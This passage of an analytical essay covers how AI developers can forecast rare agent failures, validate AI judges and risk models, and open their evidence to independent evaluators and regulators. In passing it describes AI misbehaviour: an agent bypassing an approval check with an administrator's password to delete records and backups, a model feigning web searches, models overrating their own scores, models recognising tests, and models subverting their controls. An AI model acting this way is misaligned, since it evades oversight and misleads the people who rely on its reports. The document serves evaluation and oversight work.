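The method reduces the number of requests needed, but each request still has to be run enough times to measure its p. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated runs by calculating the probability of one specified sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This calculation doesn't work for an agent's session with tools. To measure probabilities as low as 0.01%, the developer would need at least 10,000 runs of each job, or ten million sessions for 1,000 jobs. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping unpromising requests early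 and using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues have since combined importance sampling with extreme value theory, and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test.

### What fills the gap

Suppose a predictor puts the rate of some especially destructive action at one in a million sessions, and the developer has run 30,000 sessions without seeing it. By the rule of three, those sessions support only a rate below one in 10,000. Checking the prediction directly would take about three million sessions without the action. The remaining factor of 100 rests on the assumption that failures too rare to appear in the test follow the same pattern as the near-failures observed in it.

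*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits this assumption in two. The line must stay straight out to deployment scale, and the sample must include the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. The second part seems more dangerous for an office agent. If one request in 50,000 is to close the accounts for the year, and the agent destroys records in half of those cases, these requests alone would cause ten disasters per million sessions, ten times the predicted rate. There would still be about a 74% chance of seeing no such disaster in all 30,000 test sessions, and the scores of the other requests would not reveal the problem.

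Schwarzer and Niekum found failures of this sort with real prompts. They took chatbot users' messages labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast about 60 times too low for another 2,050.

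This is a worse record than Jones and colleagues reported, and the choice of prompts may explain the difference. One model wrote all the queries for each substance from the same instruction, so a small sample probably resembled the rest. Real users' queries are more varied. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that when the line really is straight, noise in the top ten scores tends to push the forecast up, which fits the earlier finding that most forecasts were too high.

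Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split the training requests into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the result in the deployment set. They block any change that would raise a request's risk, so that the model doesn't become predictable by becoming worse. In a game where the model must never reveal a password, this training cut the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60. But it can presumably help only with kinds of request that appear in the training set, so a developer that had never thought of year-end accounting would gain little.

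*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents another method for estimating how often a model fails on a given prompt, for failures that safety training has made rare. The method compares the model before and after that training to calculate how the training changed the probability of each next word. It then reverses that change and continues past the original model until the failure becomes common. It counts failures there, uses the failing answers to calculate how fast the rate falls toward the trained model, and extrapolates to estimate the trained model's failure rate.

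In the main example, a model writes one line of code to compare two passwords, and fails if an attacker could learn something from how long the comparison takes. A batch of 1,024 answers from an altered model contained 124 failures, enough to estimate a rate that would take hundreds of thousands of answers from the unaltered model to measure. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates down to about one in 100,000.

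These direct counts are the study's best feature because they show how far the extrapolation can be trusted on similar tasks. However, the tasks were short pieces of code that a program could check, and the method works only if safety training suppressed the failure. If training had introduced the failure, reversing the training would make the failure even rarer.

### Calibration and the Brier score

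A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose the developer's predictor gives, for each of 100 kinds of office job, the chance that the next version of the agent will break a rule at least once in 50 runs. The developer then runs the new version:

| Forecast | Kinds of job | Kinds with a violation | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
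| 30% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 70% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

The predictor ranks the jobs well, but its risk forecasts are ten percentage points too low throughout. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if the 10% forecasts were right and the jobs were independent, the first row would have ten or more violations only about one time in 40.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell risky jobs from safe ones. For each forecast, the developer takes the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a violation, 0 for none), squares it, and averages the results. Lower is better:

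| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The predictor's own | 0.194 |
| The same forecasts raised by ten points | 0.184 |
| 38% for every job, the overall share | 0.236 |

The last forecaster is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because its forecasts don't help the developer identify which jobs to worry about. The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe. A score that counted only correct yes-or-no calls would treat forecasts of 51% and 99% the same.

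The Brier score barely distinguishes good forecasts of rare failures from bad ones. If a failure has a true probability of one in 10,000, a forecaster who says "never" scores on average only 0.00000001 worse than one who gives the correct probability. A logarithmic score has the opposite problem, because it becomes infinite if a forecaster says "never" and the failure happens. Parulekar and Liu designed a family of proper scores for rare events. These scores stay finite when the forecast is zero, treat a tenfold error in much the same way whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million, and let the evaluator choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates.

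A developer who asks the agent itself for a forecast may get one that is too optimistic. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, had each model read the log of its own work and predict its score on hidden tests. Every model's predictions were too high on average, by 13 to 40 points out of 100.

### Predicting a new system from earlier ones

The 100 forecasts in the example all concern one new version. If that version is unusually careless, the forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction, so the developer needs results from several versions before it can judge the predictor. One quick way to get them is back-testing, in which the researcher gives the predictor only information available at some past date, then compares its forecasts with what followed.

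*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and others, back-tested a predictor of model ability. A test stops distinguishing between models once they can all pass it, so the predictor uses transcripts of problems the models solved instead of scores. A judge compares transcripts from new models with transcripts from the previous half-year's models, whose abilities are known, and the predictor converts these comparisons into a forecast of how well each new model will do on harder problems.

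For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error was about a fifth of the baseline's. But the baseline was weak because it predicted that each new model would only match the average ability of models from the previous half-year, and new models are usually better. A line fitted to past progress would have been a stronger baseline.

The predictor did worse in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat even that baseline in four of ten periods. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, a new kind of system that works through a problem at length before answering. A developer who used such a predictor to decide whether one of these models needed stronger safeguards would have received false reassurance.

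How well a test shows that a predictor will work on new systems also depends on how new the tested systems are. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts whether agents will complete programming tasks. In one of its tests, a "new" agent is an unseen combination of a language model and supporting software that had each appeared separately in the predictor's training data. Success on that test is much weaker evidence than success on a model from a new generation. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a predictor on each of six models after training it on the other five. Adding details of how the agents behaved made the Brier score slightly worse (0.220 against 0.204), but with only six models the difference could easily be chance.

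Predicting what an agent can do does not answer the developer's question, because an agent that can delete a ledger might not do it. OpenAI has come closer to answering it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader did the same count on real conversations with the new model.

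Williams and colleagues froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated their software after the model's release. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 84% of the time, counting only kinds whose rate changed by at least half. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, against 54% for the prompts.

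For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall as the simulation. This forecast was only slightly worse by one measure and no worse by another, because many rates barely changed. Where rates did change, the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Any developer that reports accurate forecasts should therefore also report how accurate a forecast of no change would have been.

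The largest error was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for the model using its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the live product, a fault in verification that a developer can fix. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the test software had copied the product perfectly.

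The same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome, so if it overlooks a kind of deception, it will do so both times and the two figures will agree. Better software would not fix this. The study shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will report, but the grader itself needs to be validated against human judgments. Williams and colleagues also note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

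### Risk models with simulated experts

A failure rate is still not a measure of harm. Risk models try to cover the remaining distance. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), several of them at the research organisation SaferAI, built nine models of how criminals and states might use AI in cyberattacks. Each multiplies four factors:

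expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step of the attack. In an invented example, 100 gangs each making 20 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per successful attack, would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised these figures to 120 gangs, 30 attempts, 8% and $600,000, the damage would more than triple to about $173 million, even though no factor rose by more than 60%.

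The researchers told experts the hardest task that an AI system could solve on a hacking benchmark and asked how each of these factors would change if attackers had that system. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. This scenario alone required about 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 give estimates as five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

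On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when quantities are multiplied together, so if three are each 70% too low, their product is 37 times too low. In some cases, the human experts estimated an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The simulated experts also disagreed less with each other and sometimes expected less damage from a more capable AI system.

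The human estimates were not a reliable reference standard either. One expert, asked how much AI would raise a figure, gave an estimate that was only a third of the starting value. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated experts without knowing the true risk by having panels of them predict similar, publicly available figures, the success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. The panels saw every agent's result except one and predicted the missing figure. Panels simulated with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

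These are good results, but the simulated experts gave ranges around their estimates that were too narrow. The ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the missing agent was better than all the others, as is the case when a developer releases its most capable system yet. A panel that predicts benchmark scores well may still be poor at predicting how many criminals will take up a new tool.

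Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts, including the ransomware scenario. The simulated panels again matched people better on probabilities than on counts. On one question, both simulated panels gave ransom figures that were far too low. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the typical ransom by the share of victims who pay, although the question concerned only those who pay. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human ones. A human panel could also have misread the question, but reconvening it would have taken months.

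Five simulated experts provide less evidence than five people. Giving the same model a different personality changed its estimates by an average of 2.4 points before discussion and only 0.5 points after a round of it. Using a different model changed them by more than 4 points even after discussion. A developer that uses simulated experts should therefore use several models and treat the disagreement between them as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

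### When the harm has never happened

None of these checks compares a predicted catastrophe with a real one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not occurred, whereas insurers can check a flood model against flood records and banks can compare forecasts with outcomes. Waiting for these catastrophes in order to validate a model would defeat the model's purpose.

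Sceptics have several good arguments that such scores cannot be validated and may do harm by looking precise. The inputs are often so uncertain that a plausible change in one of them reverses the conclusion. A detailed model can hide this uncertainty, because more detail means more guesses. The list of scenarios is also incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many of the risks are unanticipated as well as unobserved, so nobody has assigned them a probability. Jackson and colleagues likewise warn that a total over a few chosen scenarios may be a lower bound. Using simulated experts is also circular, because they are built in much the same way as the systems whose risk they estimate.

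Defenders reply that a developer cannot avoid estimating the risk, because releasing the agent means judging that risk acceptable, whether or not anyone wrote down a number. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a verdict such as "moderate risk" does not. The ransom question is a small example, since nobody could have found the misreading without an explicit figure and the reasoning behind it. This shows that explicit estimates are easier to correct, but it does not show that they are accurate or lead to better decisions.

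The two positions conflict less once it is clear what the score will be used for. To decide whether approval checks or better backups would prevent more damage, the developer only needs to rank the two correctly, and agreement among several rough models gives some reason to trust the ranking. To claim that the chance of a disaster is below one in a million, the developer needs a reliable upper bound, which an unvalidated model cannot provide. Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction between setting priorities and enforcing a threshold.

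The developer can still test parts of the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that human extinction cannot be the endpoint of an experiment and proposes measuring intermediate steps, such as the chance that people detect a dangerous behaviour in time and the chance that they then stop it. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to check single components, such as how much an AI system helps novice hackers.

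In the running case, a company would permanently lose its financial records only if the agent tried to delete them, the approval check failed to block it, and the backup could not be restored. Suppose the developer estimates these chances as one in 10,000 sessions, one in 20, and one in 50. Multiplying them gives one loss in 10 million sessions, and supporting that figure directly would take about 30 million sessions without a loss. The estimates for the approval check and the backup are much easier to test, because a few hundred staged deletions and a few hundred attempts to restore a backup would show whether they are roughly right.

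Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that each one still holds after the earlier steps have gone wrong. If the agent gets past the approval check by using an administrator's password, the same password may let it delete the backups. If restoration failed half the time in those cases, the chance of permanent loss would be one in 400,000, or 25 times higher. The developer should therefore test restoration after deletions that got past the check, not only ordinary ones.

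After release, the developer can test the model's estimates against near-misses. If the model implies 100 blocked deletions in the first million sessions and the logs contain 400, the estimate was too low, and the developer learns this without anyone losing a file. Jackson and colleagues caution that AI near-misses are poorly documented and that companies have reasons not to report them. A low count is also ambiguous, because the agent may rarely attempt a deletion or the check may rarely detect one. The developer can tell which by comparing the log of blocked attempts with a record of which files disappeared.

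## Who checks the evidence, and what current rules require

The developer in the running case has so far checked its own work. It wrote the scenarios, chose the judge and hired the engineers who labelled the transcripts, and every week of delay costs it money. A bank that validates its own models has the same conflict of interest. Bank supervisors address it through "effective challenge", which depends on the reviewers' expertise, independence and power to get changes made.

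### Effective challenge when a developer grades itself

A reviewer of the forbidden-action test needs to know how language models work. The reviewer should also understand the operator's approval rules, be able to follow a long command log, and realise that an estimate of a judge's specificity from 94 transcripts cannot support a failure rate of 1%.

A reviewer's independence depends mostly on whether they gain from a particular result. If the engineer who wrote the judge's rubric also validates the judge, a bad result reflects badly on their own work. The Federal Reserve warns banks about mismatched incentives between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. It also holds that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Moving reviewers to another department won't help if their bonuses depend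 on the same release date as the developers' bonuses.

A reviewer's power to force changes is probably the hardest part to arrange. Suppose a developer has promised to release an agent only if the upper bound on its violation rate is below 0.1%. With 4,000 sessions in which the judge finds no violations, and a judge that catches 83% of violations, the bound is 0.09%, so the agent passes. Two days before the launch, a reviewer labels a new sample and finds that the judge catches only 60%. The bound rises to 0.125%, and the agent fails. Unless the reviewer has the power to stop the launch or demand more sessions, they can only report the finding.

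An outsider can check whether reviewers have power over a developer by asking what they have made it change. If they raised 30 objections in a year and none led to a change in a judge, a scenario or a release date, either the evaluations were excellent or the developer was free to ignore the reviewers. A model may find faults in an evaluation with little effort, but it doesn't supply this power, because a person still has to decide whether to delay the release.

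### Independent people, data and judging models

A developer can hire an independent firm and still give it data that hides the problem. If the developer sends only the sessions that the judge flagged, the firm cannot discover what the judge missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, the judge missed 20 violations among the 9,800 sessions it passed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the firm would have to read nearly 1,400 of those sessions, chosen at random, which would take about 450 hours.

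Using another company's model as the judge removes one source of bias, since the judge no longer grades models from its own family. It helps less if the developer's staff choose the judge after seeing the verdicts. Suppose three outside models flag 0.8%, 1.1% and 1.4% of sessions, and the limit for release is 1%. A team under pressure can find reasons to prefer the first model, the only one with a result below the limit. Models from different companies may also share errors, so a new judge needs the same comparison with human labels as the old one.

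Confidentiality is also an obstacle to using an independent judge. The judge model often belongs to a competitor, and the transcripts may contain confidential details of an unreleased product. The developer could run a downloadable model on its own machines instead, though it might have to accept a weaker judge.

If a developer can make only one part of the evaluation independent, I would choose the data, because using an independent judge doesn't reveal a biased sample. An outsider who draws a random sample from the complete log and has people label it can find out whether the judge is too lenient, no matter who built it.

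### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses the model internally, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and the model may recognise the test.

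In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators much deeper access, and evaluators wanted details. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a proposal by Adam Gleave, the head of the research organisation FAR.AI. He proposed that evaluators compare versions of a model saved during training, inspect the training environments, and use transcripts and evaluation logs to check the company's claims. The transcripts and logs would let outsiders check the evaluation itself.

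Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. These match two of the three parts of effective challenge. The third is influence, which METR gains by publishing, though this is weaker than the power to stop a release.

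OpenAI's programme began in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors can use some internal models and learn about some training processes, and can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

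Critics told NPR that this falls well short of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that there are no standards yet for such assessments.

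Access matters for what it lets a reviewer check, a point that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. For an automated evaluation, the differences are large:

| What the reviewer receives | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The final report | Whether the conclusions follow from the reported scores |
| All transcripts and verdicts | How often the judge is wrong, by labelling a new sample |
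| A working copy of the instrument | Whether it catches planted failures, and whether another judge or auditor changes the result |
| Training records and conversations with staff | Whether the target practised on similar scenarios, and which problems the staff already know about |

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI comes closest to having outsiders check the evaluations themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work at OpenAI's offices to review the scope and quality of the company's own alignment evaluations. The team will investigate how well these capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score it. If the team compares OpenAI's graders with human readers, it could address the main weakness of OpenAI's deployment forecasts, which used the same grader for both the prediction and the outcome.

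*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader task, in which six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. One of the project's four areas is whether evaluations can bring out such behaviour at all. Six people could read an audit the size of Anthropic's (4,100 sessions) in about six weeks. Four months is therefore long enough for a serious check of a judge, but the team also has three other areas to cover.

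Limited access might prevent a definite finding. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach one. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because "we found no subversion" means little unless readers know where the team could look.

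The independence of outside evaluators is also in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long been concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also raises doubts about the state of the science. Shared beliefs are harder to disclose than financial holdings, and they could bias an evaluator towards alarm as well as leniency. Publishing the labelled transcripts where possible would partly address this by letting people with other views grade them too.

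### What the rules say about evaluation evidence

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to show that they comply with the Act.

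Signatories commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is sound within the test setting, and externally valid if it is a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere. It is reproducible if others can get consistent results from the same inputs and conditions. In the running case, a judge that misses violations would threaten internal validity, and a simulated manager who behaves unlike real managers would threaten external validity.

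The Code lists simulations among the methods a company may use, but it sets no minimum accuracy for an AI judge and doesn't require a test of how realistic a simulated user is. A signatory has to describe how it scored its evaluations and give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five transcripts from the 10,000 sessions in the example would have about a 1% chance of including a violation that the judge missed. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need them to check a judge. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company searches but finds nobody qualified.

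Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is closer to everyday evaluation work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced an initial public draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The practices are voluntary, so they do not require a judge to pass any test, and the draft covers automated benchmarks rather than every kind of simulated red-teaming.

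A related publication, NIST AI 800-3, offers statistical methods for stating how uncertain a benchmark score is. NIST demonstrated them on 22 leading models and three benchmarks with fixed answer keys, so the demonstration does not show how to account for errors by an AI judge. In November, NIST opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability people gain from using it.

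None of these documents fully covers an office agent. The international network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document in July (NAAIMES, 2026), but it excludes the interpretation of results and red-team testing, including the parts of that testing that developers can automate. It also excludes evaluations of agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them, and it refers readers elsewhere for matters such as sandbox configuration.

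California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and use third parties. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe an evaluation method or a test for AI judges or simulations. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so one company's loss of its financial records would rarely qualify.

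SB 53 does not require an outside audit. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the work and makes sure the company fixes the problems. On paper this resembles effective challenge, with the committee rather than the auditor holding the power to force changes.

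The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. The White House says each company will hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

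OpenAI presents its embedded pilot as a way of meeting the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but argues that the pilot provides less access than the company's chief executive had promised. The pilot could meet the accord and still fall short of that promise because the accord specifies so little about what an auditor must be able to see.

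| Rule | Does it bind? | Does it set a test for AI judges or simulations? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act binds, but signing the Code is voluntary | Only general standards of validity and reproducibility |
| NIST AI 800-2 | No, it is draft guidance | None that a developer has to pass |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for the largest developers | No, developers describe their own methods |
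| White House accord | No | No |

### Whether rules should fix the methods

The case for detailed rules starts with how much a developer can leave undisclosed under a vague term like "validity". Two companies could both report that an AI judge found violations in 0.5% of sessions. If one judge catches 90% of violations and the other 20%, and neither raises false alarms, the true rates are about 0.6% and 2.5%. None of the four rules requires either company to publish the share of violations its judge catches. A developer that measures this share and reports the corrected rate of 2.5% will look worse than a competitor that never checked and reports 0.5%, so voluntary good practice puts careful companies at a disadvantage.

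Requiring companies to hire an auditor does not solve this if the audit covers the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. It warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. An auditor who confirms that a company ran its judge, without checking whether the judge was right, would give the company a certificate that is of little use to customers.

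Opponents of detailed rules can point to how quickly good methods become unreliable. Suppose a rule written in 2025 had required developers to report how often a model says that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 would then have looked much better than its predecessor because it mentioned tests less often, even though it recognised them more often. Developers would also train and tune towards any fixed test, which would make passing it weaker evidence each year. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes an essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

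These objections are strong against rules that specify a benchmark, a judge or a prompt, but weaker against a rule that specifies what a developer has to show. For example, a developer could be required to report how many real violations its judge caught and missed, on new transcripts labelled by people outside the development team. That requirement would have made sense in 2023 and still does, although the judges have changed completely. It could also become outdated, for instance if people can no longer label the transcripts reliably, so it should have a review date. I think the case for requiring this kind of evidence is much better than the case for standardising the method.

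### A credibility file for an outside reviewer

A developer does not have to wait for a rule before making its evidence checkable. It could give an outside reviewer a file with these contents:

| Item | Contents in the running case | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planned release, the definition of a forbidden action, the highest acceptable rate, and the date the developer fixed each | Whether the developer moved the limit after seeing the results |
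| Role of the evidence | The other evidence for the release, and a model risk rating for each kind of failure | What would remain without the judge |
| Inventory of models | Every model that wrote scenarios, played a person, invented tool results or graded, with its maker and its relation to the agent | Whether one model, or one family, fills several roles |
| Run record | The versions, settings, transcripts and exclusions needed to repeat the run, with the verification results | Whether the totals add up and planted failures reached the final count |
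| Judge validation | The labelled transcripts, how the developer sampled them, who labelled them, and the catches, misses and false alarms for each kind of violation | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
| Realism of the simulation | The sources of the scenarios, comparisons with real jobs, the number of sessions that reached the forbidden folder, and signs that the agent suspected a test | Whether the agent had a realistic opportunity to break the rule |
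| Calculation | The number of scenarios and runs, the corrections, the upper bound, and the code that produced them | Whether the bound holds under other reasonable assumptions |
| Forecasts | Each predicted rate with its date, the later outcome, and a forecast of no change for comparison | Whether past predictions were accurate |
| Independence and access | Who paid the reviewers, chose the data and built the judge, and every request for access that the developer refused | Which faults an earlier reviewer could not have found |
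| Objections | Each objection, the developer's reply, and any change that followed | Whether the reviewers had any power |
| Expiry | The changes to the agent or instrument that call for new tests, and the results of monitoring after release | Whether the evidence still describes the product on sale |

The file should include a working copy of the instrument, such as the judge in the example, so that a reviewer can test it. In one week, a reviewer could read about 120 transcripts. If these all came from the 9,800 sessions that the judge passed, there would be about a 22% chance that they included at least one of its 20 misses. The reviewer would learn more by planting 30 realistic violations in other transcripts and running the judge on them. A judge that catches 83% of such violations should flag about 25, and one that catches 20% should flag about six.

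## When model-generated evidence may replace direct testing

Even if every item in such a file is in order, a reviewer must still decide how much direct testing the developer can skip. Regulators of drugs, medical devices and vehicles have faced the same decision with other kinds of computer models. They gave narrow permissions, and their documents state which physical tests are still required.

### Computer predictions in place of a bacterial test

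Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, some of which can damage DNA and cause cancer. The standard laboratory check is the bacterial reverse mutation assay, or Ames test, which exposes bacteria to the chemical and looks for mutations. Drug regulators and companies agree on common standards through an international council, whose guideline ICH M7 covers these impurities. The current version, the FDA's *M7(R2) Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), sometimes allows a company to use computer predictions instead of the Ames test.

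The company runs two programs that use the impurity's chemical structure to predict whether it causes mutations. One is built on rules that experts wrote and the other on statistical patterns in past test results. If both predict that the impurity does not cause mutations, and patients would take in no more than 1 mg of it a day, the company does not need further genetic toxicity testing. The FDA confirms this in its questions and answers on the guideline, and adds that a visual check of the structure is not enough.

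The guideline does not cover biological products, herbal products or drugs for advanced cancer, among others. It deals only with mutations, not with other kinds of damage to chromosomes. If a program raises an alert, the company can run the Ames test or keep the impurity below a strict limit, usually 1.5 micrograms a day for long-term use. If the chemical is outside the range that one program can assess, the company has to do more, such as compare it with similar chemicals that laboratories have tested. An Ames test result always takes precedence over the prediction.

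These programs make mistakes. *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, a white paper written while the guideline was still a draft, compares results from companies that mostly relied on one rule-based program. At every company, at least 78% of the "safe" predictions were right, and expert review often raised that to above 90%. A wrong prediction could matter, because 1 mg is about 670 times the 1.5-microgram limit. That limit is very conservative, but regulators evidently accepted some risk of error in return for less testing.

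The programs also have to meet conditions that AI judges usually don't. The FDA asks for a defined test result to predict, a disclosed algorithm, a stated range of chemicals, evidence of accuracy, and information about the chemical mechanism. The program should warn the user when it has too little information for a reliable prediction. A language model will usually give a verdict on any transcript, even one very different from those in the validation sample. The developer in the running case could add a similar safeguard by sending engineers every session that is longer than those in the sample or uses a new tool. It could also copy the pairing of methods and pass a session only if both the judge and a fixed program that searches the log for forbidden commands find nothing.

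### Virtual patients in place of animals

An artificial pancreas for people with type 1 diabetes combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that chooses the dose. Too much insulin can lower blood sugar dangerously, so developers need evidence about the algorithm before they try it on people. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova that the FDA accepted in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of such algorithms. In April 2008, the agency allowed a trial in people based solely on simulated results. According to UVA Health, this cut development time from several years to six months.

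The simulator contains 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and imitates the errors of three commercial sensors and the delays of two pumps. The researchers checked that the virtual patients' responses to insulin varied about as much as real patients' did. They also used the simulator to reproduce glucose readings from children in a clinical study and from adults in experiments that deliberately lowered their blood sugar.

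The simulator replaced animal trials, which were themselves a poor substitute for testing in patients. An AI judge often lacks this advantage. A small animal trial reveals little about how patients differ from one another, and testing on 300 virtual patients arguably reveals more. Simulation is also much faster. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a full day of treatment takes under two seconds.

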